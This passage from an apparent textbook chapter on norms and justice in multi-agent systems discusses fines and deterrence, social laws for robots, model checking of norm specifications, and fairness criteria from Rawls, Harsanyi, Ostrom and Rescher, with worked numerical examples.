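The override lets the car move but does not make the trip permissible. Nora is operating a car that has no certificate, which meets both conditions of the prohibition, so she violates it all the way to the hospital. The designers could change the antecedent to "the car has no certificate and there is no emergency", which would make the trip lawful but require them to define an emergency. They could also keep the prohibition as it is and let the regulator excuse Nora after she explains herself. This second option works better for cases that nobody foresaw, but Nora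 would not know while driving whether she will be excused.

The override also brings back the problem the device was meant to solve. An owner can falsely declare an emergency to go to the beach, and the declaration will work, just as the administrator's unauthorised account works. Singh recommends regimenting conduct inside an organisation's own software, which can refuse any unauthorised request, and using prohibitions for conduct outside it. Every prohibition then needs a sanction, because nothing else deters the subject. By this reasoning, the designers should prohibit false declarations and set a sanction for making them.

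### When a fine deters

Suppose that an agent cares only about its expected payoff. It gains g by violating a norm, the chance of detection is p, and the fine is F. It violates the norm when

g > pF.

If a false declaration is worth 3 to the owner and the regulator detects a quarter of them, a fine of 10 has an expected cost of only 2.5, so the owner falsely declares an emergency. The regulator can deter the owner by raising the fine above 12 or the detection rate above 30%.

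Small changes in the rules can determine whether a fine deters violations. If owners who are caught also lose what they gained, the violation is worth 0.75 × 3 − 2.5 = −0.25 on average, and the original fine of 10 is enough. Wrongful fines weaken deterrence: if the regulator fines 5% of honest drivers, an honest driver pays 0.5 on average, so the fine deters only gains below 2. An agent that owns 8 cannot pay more than 8, so the regulator has to catch more than three in eight violations, however large the official fine.

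Many organisations cannot collect fines. In another set of slides, *Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, Singh identifies the threat of expulsion as an organisation's main hold over its members. In the inequality, F is then the value that the violator still places on membership, which may be very little for somebody about to leave.

A fine's one advantage over the device is that people with a strong enough reason can break the rule and pay. An expected fine of 5 deters a trip worth 3 but not a trip to hospital worth 100. But the violator's gain is a poor measure of whether the violation was justified, since a wealthy owner who is late for a flight may also value the trip at more than 5. Accountability helps here because an explanation can distinguish the two cases.

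The inequality applies only to agents that calculate in this way. People often obey rules when nobody is watching, and an agent with an individual ethical posture may weigh harm to others against its own gain. For such agents, the inequality overstates the fine needed. It is most useful as a worst-case test for software designed to maximise its user's payoff.

### Social laws and the cost of finding them

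The early theory of norm design assumed that every agent would obey, so it needed no fines. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) considers robots that share a space but have different programmers. It proposes a "social law", such as keeping to the right, that all programmers follow and can rely on others to follow. This is a compromise between having a single programmer plan every movement, which is impractical when robots come and go, and having the robots negotiate whenever their paths cross, which might happen at every step.

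The first example is a grid of n × n squares, where two robots collide if they occupy the same square. The first traffic law sends every robot along a single loop that snakes through the whole grid. This prevents collisions without requiring sensors, but on a 100 × 100 grid a robot may need 9,999 moves to reach the square just behind it.

Their second law assumes that robots can see adjacent squares and that there are few of them, on the order of √n. It lays a coarse network of one-way lanes over the grid, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and prescribes a fixed pattern of movement and waiting inside the blocks between lanes. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that no collisions occur and that a robot that could reach its goal in t steps on an empty grid has a plan that takes

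t + 2n + o(n)

time units, where o(n) is a term that becomes negligible relative to n as the grid grows. A trip of n steps therefore takes about three times as long as it would on an empty grid. Robots still choose their own destinations and routes. If the robots can also start moving again cheaply after a stop, the designers can drop most of the waiting, and Shoham and Tennenholtz remark that better acceleration may be worth more than a sophisticated communication scheme.

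The general theory defines a social law as a set of constraints, each banning an action in every state where some condition is true. It calls a state "focal" if an agent may start from it or want to reach it. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan guaranteed to take it from one to the other, whatever other agents lawfully do. Each additional ban makes other agents more predictable but also removes an action that some agent may need.

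A designer can't just try every possible law. Even if each action is either banned or allowed everywhere, 30 actions give more than a billion combinations. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in all cases.

The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a problem of law design. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause in a list true, where each clause has a form such as "x or y or not z". Each clause becomes one stage of an agent's journey. The agent can pass a stage with an action that stands for one of the clause's terms, but the action works only if the law bans the action for the opposite term. A law that lets the agent complete the journey therefore gives a solution to the puzzle,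 and a fast method for finding useful laws would solve every such puzzle quickly.

This result concerns the worst case, and designers need to find a law only once as long as the system stays the same. Shoham and Tennenholtz also identify kinds of systems in which the search is fast. In one kind, agents are built from a small number of components, such as a robot's position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component. Another has a limit on the transitions out of each state, a fixed number of focal states, and plans that are short and follow a predictable sequence. Dropping any one of these three conditions makes the problem NP-complete again. For a class of normative systems more general than fixed social laws, the search is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that the worst cases provably need exponential time.

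A system may have many useful laws. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, prefer those that constrain agents least, because an agent with more freedom can adapt to changes in its goals or abilities without disturbing others. Neither usefulness nor minimality depends on whether the goals are worth achieving. If "inside somebody else's house" is a focal state, a useful law must allow agents to get in, including burglars. The designers' values therefore enter through the choice of focal states, which the theory takes as given.

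It also assumes that agents obey the law. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when different designers build the agents, some of them may find it irrational to do so. A robot that ignores the waiting rule reaches its goal sooner as long as the others follow it. The theorem about collisions then no longer applies, and the designer has to return to the inequality g > pF.

### Checking a specification against requirements

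Designers often already have a set of norms and can use model checking to find out whether it does what the stakeholders asked for. They describe the system as a finite set of states with the possible steps between them, and write each requirement as a formula. A program then searches all the states the system can reach. If a requirement fails, the program usually returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

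In *Revani*, Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2016) apply this technique to privacy in sociotechnical systems. They observe that software engineers usually consider people and organisations early in a project but leave them out of the final specification. Revani represents norms alongside technical mechanisms and checks whether the two together satisfy the stakeholders' requirements.

Nora's car can serve as a small worked case. Suppose the stakeholders have two requirements:

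- Nobody drives an uncertified car for more than an hour unless there is an emergency.
- In an emergency, the owner can always keep driving.

With the disabling device alone, the first requirement holds but the second fails. In the counterexample, the certificate expires, the car drives for an hour, a passenger falls ill, and the device stops the car. Adding the power to override satisfies the second requirement but violates the first, because an owner can now declare an emergency that doesn't exist. If the designers also prohibit false declarations, the first requirement holds on every path where owners comply but fails on some where they don't, so the result depends on how the checker treats violations.

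A checker that discarded all paths with violations would approve a specification that relies on everybody's honesty. Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2019), in *Desen*, include the social tier in the verification and allow for agents that violate norms. They also supply design patterns, reusable ways to revise a specification that fails, for example by changing a norm or a technical control. They tried the patterns on a hospital emergency scenario and ran a study in which the patterns helped people with little experience of modelling norms. They then simulated the emergency to compare specifications, including some that participants had written. Adding the simulation was sensible because a model checker can show that a violation is possible without showing how often it will happen.

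The car's two requirements conflict, which is typical. Computer scientists call the first a safety property (something bad never happens) and the second a liveness property (something good eventually happens). A hospital that lets physicians open records without consent during emergencies gains liveness but loses some privacy. It may prefer one specification on an ordinary day and another during a disaster, so it makes sense to compare specifications separately for each mode. The checker can compute which properties each specification satisfies, but the stakeholders have to decide which failure is more acceptable.

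Model size is the main practical limit. A model with 20 yes-or-no facts has up to 1,048,576 states, and each additional fact doubles that maximum. Designers keep models small by leaving things out, and a proof covers only what they kept. For example, if the model of Nora's car has no state in which the certificate database is down, checking the model cannot produce a counterexample that involves an outage.

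### Choosing norms for the values they promote

A norm can promote a value to a greater or lesser degree, whereas a requirement is either met or not. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra (2022) measure how far a set of norms promotes a value along the paths that the norms allow. A designer can then search for the norms that score highest. Their example is a tax system, and an invented one with two residents can illustrate the idea.

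One resident earns 12 and the other 4. The value is equality, which for simplicity means a small gap between their final incomes. The norm requires both to pay a share t of their income into a pot, which the government divides equally between them. If both comply, the gap shrinks from 8 to 8 − 8t. If the richer resident evades the tax and escapes detection, the gap grows to 8 + 4t, because the poorer one still pays and the richer one still collects half the pot.

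| Tax rate | Gap if both comply | Gap if the richer resident evades undetected | Gain from evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 25% | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 4 | 10 | 3 |

A designer who assumes compliance will prefer a tax rate of 50% to one of 25%. But suppose the tax office fines evaders 10 and catches a quarter of them. The expected fine is 2.5, so a self-interested resident pays a 25% tax but evades a 50% one. The lower rate then does more for equality, and the best rate this fine can enforce is just under 42%. How well a norm aligns with a value therefore depends on the probabilities the designer assigns to the paths, which depend on how people react.

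The score also depends on how the designer turns the value into a number. "Equality" could mean a small gap between rich and poor or a high minimum income, and the two can favour different taxes. In *Multi-user Norm Consensus*, Serramia, Criado and Luck (2024) avoid values altogether because users may understand a value such as privacy in different ways. They instead ask people which actions they find appropriate in which contexts.

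### Norms that several users accept

In one example, Anna, Ben and Claire are about to meet in a room with a smart assistant, which has to decide what it may share. Anna approves of sharing files but not voice recordings, which are a type of file. Ben approves of sharing files. Claire approves of sharing if the assistant notifies people. The assistant knows nothing else about their preferences.

Anna approves of files in general but objects to recordings, which are files, so her views contradict each other if taken literally. Serramia and colleagues resolve this by interpreting her as approving of all files except recordings. Their method passes each approval down from a general context to more specific ones until it meets an explicit objection. It then looks for combinations of contexts that cover everybody's approval.

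This search is a version of the set cover problem, in which one tries to cover a whole group with as few sets as possible. In slightly reduced form, let f stand for all files, r for files other than recordings and n for notification. Each is 1 if the norm's condition includes it and 0 otherwise. The program minimises

f + 2r + n

where r costs more because it is a narrower context than f and the designers want norms to be general. Only r covers Anna, so r ≥ 1. Either f or r covers Ben, so f + r ≥ 1. Only n covers Claire, so n ≥ 1. A last constraint, f + r ≤ 1, stops the program from choosing a context along with a special case of it. The solution is r = n = 1 and f = 0, and the norm permits the assistant to share files other than voice recordings if it notifies people. The program then excludes this solution and searches again until it finds no more.

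Serramia and colleagues prove that every norm in the resulting set reflects a consensus, that every consensus has a norm, and that no smaller set would do the same job. The second property is roughly the opposite of what Fitoussi and Tennenholtz wanted, since the norms regulate the agent wherever the users agree and don't try to leave it free. The difference makes sense because a minimal law protects the plans of many independent agents, and the assistant in the meeting room has no plans of its own worth protecting.

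Although set cover is NP-hard, the method was fast enough in tests. Serramia and colleagues generated 4,200 artificial problems, each with 100 contexts and five users, and solved them on a 2018 laptop. The program found 179,296 consensuses, taking under 0.04 seconds each on average and never more than 0.9 seconds. Problems took longest when almost no context was a special case of another, and when the program had about a fifth of the preferences. Since no real users supplied preferences, the tests do not show whether people would accept the norms.

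There is reason to doubt that they always would, because the method assumes that someone who approves of an action in general approves of it in every special case they haven't excluded. Serramia and colleagues themselves mention that laughing is appropriate at a birthday party but not at a funeral, though both are social gatherings. If a user approves of laughing at social gatherings and forgets to exclude funerals, the method counts them as approving of laughing at funerals. People seldom list all their exceptions in advance, and where privacy is involved, a forgotten exception can do harm.

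Disagreement causes a different problem. Ben's approval covers voice recordings and Anna objects to them, so the method, which requires consensus, produces no norm about them. The assistant then follows its manufacturer's default, and if that default is to share, Anna's objection has no effect. A rule that prohibits sharing whenever anybody objects would protect her, but it would also give every user a veto. Serramia and colleagues note that designers can instead require only a certain number of users to agree, which makes norms easier to reach in large groups and lets a majority override people like Anna. The choice between these rules is a systemic ethical posture, and the theorem holds only after somebody has made that choice.

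These norms are also simpler than Singh's, with a condition and a permission or prohibition but no subject or object. That is enough to control one device, but if the assistant breaks a norm by sharing a recording, the norm doesn't specify whether Anna should complain to the employer, the manufacturer or Ben.

### From legal text to a rule that software can apply

Many of the most important norms already exist as legislation, which someone must translate before software can use it. *Exploring Consequences of Privacy Policies* (2022) does this for part of HIPAA, the American law on health information, building on an earlier translation into the logic programming language Prolog. The system combines the encoded rules with a planner that constructs scenarios, so a patient, for example, can ask whether hospitals may sell her records to third parties and when they may do so without her authorisation.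 The second question is more useful for finding mistakes, because the answer may describe a situation that neither the patient nor the person who encoded the law had thought of.

*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) aims to enforce the European data protection regulation while a system is running. A program called an enforcer observes the system and instructs it to take whatever actions keep it compliant, which is a form of regimentation. This requires translating the regulation into formal rules. The paper sets out requirements for the translation and an iterative method for producing it, with a preliminary case study on part of the regulation. The enforcer will reliably apply the formal rules even where they mistranslate the regulation.

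A proof can show that a specification has a property under certain assumptions, but not that the specification translates the norm correctly. In Nora's case, the specification might record an emergency whenever the owner presses a button. The theorem that owners can always drive in an emergency would then show only that they can always drive after pressing the button. A lawyer or a driver can notice the difference, but the model checker can't detect it because it analyzes only the model.

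Within these limits, a proof covers every case in the model, including rare ones, which testing cannot do. The collision theorem holds for every combination of destinations the robots might receive. It does not address whether the destinations were worth reaching, and it holds only while all the robots obey. Shoham and Tennenholtz ended their paper by asking how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents, a question about behaviour that their theorems could not answer.

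## Justice written as formulas and procedures

A set of norms can pass every check in a model and still leave one person much worse off than another. To judge whether that is fair, designers need a rule for comparing outcomes, such as the utilitarian and egalitarian postures they might adopt for Gimli. Economists and philosophers have written several such rules as formulas. Some computer scientists doubt that one formula can settle what is fair, and have instead written procedures for a group to decide for itself.

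### Five formulas and four policies

Suppose John, Joseph and Mary, the neighbours with solar panels, buy a shared battery and need a policy for drawing power from it. Each policy gives them levels of well-being, or utilities, of u₁, u₂ and u₃ respectively.

- The utilitarian sum is u₁ + u₂ + u₃. The best policy has the highest sum.
- Under maximin, the best policy is the one whose worst-off person fares best.
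- Leximin works like maximin but breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third, and so on.
- Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product u₁ × u₂ × u₃. The best policy has the highest product.
- The Gini index measures inequality. It adds up the gaps between every pair of people and divides the result by the number of people times their total utility. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and comes close to 1 when one person in a large group has everything.

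The neighbours are considering four policies, with invented figures.

| Policy | John, Joseph, Mary | Sum | Lowest | Product | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 1 | 21 | 1 | 100 | 18/63 = 0.29 |
| B | 7, 6, 5 | 18 | 5 | 210 | 4/54 = 0.07 |
| C | 9, 7, 4 | 20 | 4 | 252 | 10/60 = 0.17 |
| D | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4 | 64 | 0/36 = 0 |

A has the highest sum, although Mary gets almost nothing. B ranks first under maximin and leximin because its minimum, 5, is the highest. C ranks first under Nash welfare, which depends on proportional changes. Compared with B, C gives John 29% more, Joseph 17% more and Mary 20% less, so the product of their shares is 9/7 × 7/6 × 4/5 = 1.2 times as large. D has the lowest Gini index, zero, because everyone gets the same amount. For A, the gaps between pairs are 0, 9 and 9, which add up to 18. Dividing this by three people times a total of 21, or 63,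 gives a Gini index of about 0.29.

All three neighbours are worse off under D than under B. Philosophers call such a change levelling down, and Derek Parfit used it to challenge the view that equality is good in itself, since it is hard to see how D could be better when it is better for nobody. An egalitarian can reasonably reply that D is better in one respect but worse overall, but then choosing a policy requires a second measure alongside the Gini index. The economist Amartya Sen proposed multiplying average income by one minus the Gini index. Applied to the neighbours' utilities, this gives 5 for A, 5.56 for both B and C, and 4 for D.

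Plain maximin is also somewhat exposed to the objection. The worst-off person has 4 under both C and D, so maximin gives no reason against moving from C to D, although John would lose 5, Joseph would lose 3 and Mary would gain nothing. Leximin ranks C higher because the second-worst-off person has 7 under C and only 4 under D.

### What the numbers have to mean

Each formula works only if people's utility figures can be compared in the way it requires. Suppose we measure Mary's utility in units half the size, so that her figures double. The sum now favours C, with 24 against 22 for A, and so does maximin, because C's lowest figure becomes 7, even though only Mary's units have changed. Nash welfare still favours C, because doubling one person's figures doubles every product. But it depends on where the scale starts. Adding 10 to Mary's original figures raises A's product to 1,100 and C's only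 to 882, so Nash welfare switches to A, while the sum still favours A. People who use Nash welfare therefore have to justify a zero point, usually what each person would have if the parties reached no agreement.

The designers also have to choose what to count. If the figures in the table are kilowatt-hours, and each extra one does less good than the last, well-being might grow with the square root of the amount. The square roots sum to 7.32 for A, 7.33 for B, 7.65 for C and 6 for D, so a utilitarian who counts well-being picks C, while one who counts electricity picks A. Joshi, Chappin and Doorn built a simulation to compare principles of distribution under an external stress such as climate change. They judged the principles by the well-being of people who differ in vulnerability and access to resources.

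Designers also choose the unit to which the formula applies. If John and Mary live together and the designers compare household averages, the lowest figures for the four options are 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 4, and maximin picks C. Mary scores only 4 under C, but averaging her score with John's 9 hides this. The unit can also be smaller than a person. Suppose that Gimli scores pleasure and privacy separately, and that one option gives Frank 9 for pleasure and 1 for privacy and gives Harold 5 for each. A second option gives both men 3 for each value. Maximin over single values picks the second option because it raises the lowest score, Frank's privacy, from 1 to 3, even if Frank would gladly trade that privacy away and both men prefer the first option.

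The period over which an allocation is measured also matters. *Distributive Justice*, a set of lecture slides by Pitt and Mertzani (2024), describes flatmates who find a single biscuit left after cleaning the kitchen. If there are three of them and one eats it, the Gini index for that day is 0.67. If they take turns for three days, the index over those days is 0. Taking turns works for biscuits, but a person who needs insulin today can't wait for an allocation that evens out over several days.

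Finally, someone has to list the people whose outcomes count. If the list also included a tenant who would get 5 under C and 1 under any other policy, maximin would select C instead of B. A mistake in the list is harder to notice than a mistake in the arithmetic, because people left out have no figures that could look wrong.

### Rawls's case for maximin

Maximin owes much of its standing in ethics to Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, he imagined people choosing principles for the basic structure of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from them their class, their talents and their idea of a good life. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties and then fair equality of opportunity. They would accept inequalities in income, wealth and authority only if these brought the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. This last part, which Rawls called the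 difference principle, is the one that resembles maximin.

Rawls knew that choosing the option with the best worst case is usually far too cautious. He thought it made sense under three conditions: the people choosing can't estimate the probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they could secure, and the other options include outcomes they could hardly accept. Suppose a utility of 5 is enough for a decent life and 1 means an unheated home. Someone who might turn out to be Mary, with no idea how likely that is, then has good reason to choose B over A.

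In "Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion" (1974), Rawls separated the principle of fairness from the rule for choosing under uncertainty and gave other arguments for the principle. One is that it requires less information than the utilitarian sum, since identifying the least advantaged group and what would help it is easier than adding up everybody's utility. Another is what he called the strains of commitment. People behind the veil must make an agreement they can keep whoever they turn out to be, and Mary would struggle to keep one that leaves her with 1 so that her neighbours can have 10.

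### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's limit

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s and reached a utilitarian conclusion. In his version, the people choosing assume they are equally likely to be anyone, so the expected utility of each policy is its average utility. The averages are 7 for A, 6 for B, 6.67 for C and 4 for D, so they choose A. If the numbers measure utility properly, they already reflect how much people dislike risk, so giving extra weight to the worst case counts that dislike twice.

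In "Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?" (1975), Harsanyi attacked maximin with examples. In one, somebody with a tedious, badly paid job in New York is offered a much better one in Chicago but would have to fly there. Under maximin, they should stay because the plane might crash. Rawls can answer that his conditions for using maximin do not hold here, since the probabilities are known. A second example is harder for Rawls to answer. A doctor has only enough of an antibiotic to treat one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. If the patient with cancer counts as the worse off, maximin requires the doctor to treat that patient.

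Harsanyi's deeper complaint is that maximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off, however little they gain. If policy A gave John and Joseph 1,000 each and Mary 4.9, maximin would still select B because Mary would get 0.1 more. Rawls had said in 1971 that he did not intend the difference principle for such abstract possibilities, since in a society with just institutions the gains of the better-off would tend to spread. This prediction about economies may fail in a small, designed system.

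Rawls wrote in 1974 that the principle was a macro rather than a micro principle, and that he did not mean it for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students. Harsanyi rejected this defence in a postscript. His examples are easy to enlarge, because a health service also has to divide its budget between curable and incurable patients, and he found it strange that basic moral principles should change with the number of people involved.

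Harsanyi is right that size alone can't make the difference. Rawls has better grounds for treating the basic structure differently. People are born into it, can't easily leave it, and live with its effects all their lives, so a bad position there is rarely offset by a good one elsewhere. Bad outcomes from small decisions often are offset. Suppose the neighbours choose between A and B every day, and chance determines who gets which of the three positions. Over a year, A gives each of them an average of about 7 and B an average of about 6. Applying maximin to each day's choice means picking B every time, which leaves even the worst-off neighbour with less at the end of the year than A would have. Applying maximin to each action can therefore violate maximin applied to whole lives.

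### An agent that applies maximin to each action

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) describes agents that reward themselves for helping the worst-off. After each action, the agent compares the lowest well-being in its society with what it was before. In the general form of the rule, the agent adds a fixed reward if this minimum has risen and subtracts the same amount if it has fallen. It combines this with the rewards from its environment and learns from the total.

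Such an agent uses a formula associated with Rawls, but for a purpose he excluded. It applies the formula to single actions rather than to the basic structure of society. It measures well-being instead of Rawls's "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, which people want whatever their other goals. The rule does not give liberty priority over well-being. The time window is also much shorter, although a learning agent does take later rewards into account.

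The rule isn't quite maximin either, because the reward is the same however much the minimum rises. If the minimum falls from 5 to 2 and then climbs to 3 and 4, the agent gets one penalty and two rewards of the same size, so it ends with a net reward even though the worst-off member of the society has lost 1. An agent trained this way learns to produce many improvements, which usually helps the worst-off member but isn't the same as making the minimum as high as possible.

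The rule may still be a good one. Followers of Cohen, who want justice to govern personal choices too, would welcome an agent that gives priority to the worst-off. But Rawls's arguments do not support the rule, so its designers need other arguments and an answer to Harsanyi's doctor example. An agent has a better claim to be called Rawlsian if it follows norms that its designers chose for their effect on the long-term prospects of the least advantaged. Woodgate and colleagues come closer to this in one respect, because they want their agents' choices to spread and become fairer norms.

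### Ostrom's principles as rules for agents

None of the five formulas depends on who gets what. If John had 1 and Mary had 10 under policy A, every figure in its row would stay the same. So the formulas can't reflect that John maintained the battery or that Mary neglected her panel. Aristotle held that justice treats equals equally and unequals unequally, in proportion to their relevant similarities and differences. Pitt, Busquets and Riveret (2013), in *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems*, start from this maxim and look for ways a society of agents can decide for itself which differences are relevant.

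This approach draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Each user gains by taking more, but if everyone does so, the resource runs out. Many economists had concluded that only private ownership or central control could prevent this. Ostrom found communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and elsewhere that had successfully managed a shared resource under their own rules, and others that had failed. In 1990 she identified eight principles that the enduring institutions had in common.

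Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, translated six of them into formal logic.

| Ostrom's principle | Treatment in the formal model |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | A gatekeeper admits and excludes members |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | The method of allocation can change with the state of the resource |
| 3. A say for those affected by the rules | Members vote on the method |
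| 4. Accountable monitoring | A member checks what others take and reports any excess |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties grow with each offence |
| 6. Cheap, fast conflict resolution | Members can appeal against a sanction |
| 7. No challenge from outside authorities | The model has no outside authority |
| 8. Systems nested within larger systems | Left for later work |

They use the Event Calculus, a logic for working out what is true at each moment from a record of events. Suppose a member asks for 60 units, receives a ration of 40 and takes 60 anyway. When the monitor reports this, the rules add one to the member's count of offences and give the head of the institution the power to impose a sanction. If the head does so, the member can't make valid requests until the head lifts the sanction. After a second offence, the member may be excluded.

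The model separates powers from permissions, much as Singh did with his system administrator. An official with discretion over exclusion has the power to exclude any member, but has permission only once that member's sanctions have reached a set level. Members have the power to vote once while a ballot is open, and when it closes the head is obliged to declare the result that follows from the votes. If the head declares something else, an observer can show from the record that the head broke a rule.

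### What the simulation of Ostrom's principles found

Pitt and colleagues then simulated an institution with 100 members and 20 outsiders. They share a pool that holds up to 10,000 units. Each member asks for an average of 50 units in 90% of the time steps, so total demand averages about 4,500 units a step. The pool's refill rate changes every 50 steps and is at most 3,500 units a step in the low phases. An institution fails when the pool runs out or the last member leaves. The researchers ran each setting 100 times and measured success by the total amount that agents took from the pool over up to 500 steps. The theoretical maximum was about 2,002,000 units.

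In the first experiment, all members obeyed the rules, but half the outsiders stole. The second added members who took up to 20% more than their allocation, and others who took the wrong amount by accident. A further experiment used honest members again to test the cost of monitoring.

| Members | Principles in force | Total taken, in thousands |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 1 | 597 |
| All honest | 1–2 | 780 |
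| All honest | 1–3 | 1,993 |
| All honest | 1–4, light monitoring | 1,829 |
| All honest | 1–4, heavy monitoring | 405 |
| Half may cheat, some make mistakes | 1–3 | 765 |
| Half may cheat, some make mistakes | 1–4 | 1,000 |
| Half may cheat, some make mistakes | 1–5 | 1,537 |
| Half may cheat, some make mistakes | 1–6 | 1,581 |

With only the first principle in force, every institution failed after about 140 steps. With the first three, all of them survived to the end. When members cheated, four-fifths of the institutions with those three principles ran out of resources before step 140. Adding monitoring saved most institutions, but far more than 50 members were expelled, many for honest mistakes. Graduated sanctions gave offenders a chance to reform, so more members stayed and no pool ran out. Appeals kept even more members in, but a few institutions failed early because some cheats won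 their appeals and continued cheating.

When members were honest, every institution that used heavy monitoring collapsed before step 150. Heavy monitoring checks a tenth of the members in every step and uses 50 units per check, or 500 units per step in a full institution. It was well worthwhile where half the members cheated deliberately and nobody made mistakes, as 1,306,000 units were taken with it, compared with 606,000 without monitoring.

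Pitt and colleagues' experiments show that an institution needs different rules for different populations and has to find out which population it has. They also conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for an enduring electronic institution, but their results do not support this. The fourth principle ruined honest institutions when monitoring was heavy, and the simulation did not vary the seventh or test the eighth.

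The large gain from voting is also hard to interpret. Members voted on the allocation method at every step, choosing a queue when the pool was fairly full and rationing when it wasn't. In the runs without voting, an outside official followed the same process but only every 50 steps. The runs therefore differed in how often the method was chosen as well as in who chose it. Separating the two effects would require a simulation in which the official reconsiders at every step. Until then, the result is good evidence for responding quickly to shortages but weak evidence for self-government.

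The designers wrote graduated sanctions into this institution from the start. In *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning*, Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024) instead let learning agents explore a common-resource game under different policies. They report that graduated sanctions emerge when a simulated social planner chooses the policy.

An institution can endure and still be unfair, and the simulation measures success by a utilitarian sum that includes what thieves successfully stole. Pitt and colleagues list fairness among the problems for later work. The simulation also left out one idea of fairness in Ostrom's principles. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* states the second principle as a proportion between benefits and costs, so what users may take depends partly on the labour, materials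 or money they contribute. The simulated agents contributed nothing because the pool refilled from outside.

### Voting on competing claims

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1966 that no single standard of fair distribution is adequate. He identified seven historical standards: equality, ability and merit, effort and sacrifice, supply and demand, socially useful services, productive contribution, and need. In his view, a just distribution respects all the claims that are legitimate in the circumstances, so people must work out which claims those are and how to reconcile them. Pitt, Busquets and the computer scientist Sam Macbeth turned this into a procedure for agents in a 2012 conference paper and a 2014 article.

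As Pitt and Mertzani describe it, the procedure treats each type of claim as a voter that ranks all the agents. Each claim has to be measured by something observable, since nobody can inspect the agents' internal states. Equality is measured by what agents have received so far, need by their average demand, and contribution by what they have put into the pool. Effort is measured by how many rounds an agent has spent in the community, social usefulness by time served as head, and supply and demand by a record of compliance. The procedure has no measure for ability or merit.

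Pitt and Mertzani give a worked example with three unnamed claims and three agents, who can be given the neighbours' names. First place in a ranking earns 3 points, second place 2 and third place 1. An agent's score is the average of its points across the three claims, because the claims start with equal weights.

| | Need | Contribution | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.00 |
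| Joseph | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Mary | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |

The scores determine a queue. Joseph receives everything he asked for, then John, then Mary, until nothing is left.

The agents then vote on the weights by ranking the claims according to how well each claim served them. Mary gives 3 points to need and 1.5 each to contribution and effort. John gives 3 to contribution, 2 to effort and 1 to need. Joseph gives 3 to effort and 1.5 each to need and contribution. The totals are 5.5 for need, 6 for contribution and 6.5 for effort. The average is 6, so in the next round need counts for less and effort for more.

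Need loses weight because people vote for the claims that favour them, and only one of the three neighbours, Mary, is in great need. A majority can therefore vote down a claim that protects a minority. The equality claim, if it is in use, counteracts this because anyone who keeps missing out rises in its ranking. A designer could also protect Mary by setting a minimum weight for need that votes cannot lower.

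Pitt and Mertzani report simulations that compared this procedure with fixed weights, random allocation and equal rations. Only the version with voting kept the system going and benefited the agents that followed the rules, and those agents preferred it. Total allocations were also more equal under it than under fixed weights or rations, as measured by the Gini index. Single rounds were quite unequal, because the agents at the front of the queue got everything they wanted, but the inequalities evened out over time. The slides don't give the number of agents or runs, so they indicate the direction of the effects but not their size or reliability.

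The Gini index cannot show by itself that the procedure is fair in Rescher's sense. If contribution and effort are legitimate claims, agents that contribute more should receive more, and a just allocation would have a Gini index above 0. A low index shows that the procedure satisfied the claim of equality. To test whether it satisfied the other claims, the researchers would have to compare what each agent received with what it had contributed, needed and done.

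### Which ideas of justice researchers have coded

Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers to find which ethical principles computer scientists have put into practice. They grouped these principles under twelve headings, including utilitarianism, egalitarianism, maximin, "do no harm" and envy-freeness, which requires that nobody would prefer somebody else's share. Their 2024 revision of the survey has 21 principles, according to Woodgate (2025) in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*.

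Researchers have paid very uneven attention to these principles. The 2022 tables list 22 works under utilitarianism, six under maximin, three under envy-freeness and two under "do no harm". Eight of the utilitarian works apply the principle or give an algorithm for it, as do three of the maximin works and one of the envy-freeness works. Woodgate and Ajmeri suggest that researchers use utilitarianism more because it is better known. It is also easy to program, since adding numbers takes one line of code.

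The twelve headings do not include procedural justice (how people reach a decision), corrective justice (what one party owes another for a wrong) or relational justice (whether people stand to one another as equals). The survey's method partly explains these omissions. Its search terms included "equality", "bias" and "utilitarianism" but not "justice" or "procedure", and the researchers examined at most the first five pages of results from each search engine before following up citations. Such a search could easily miss work like that on Ostrom's principles.

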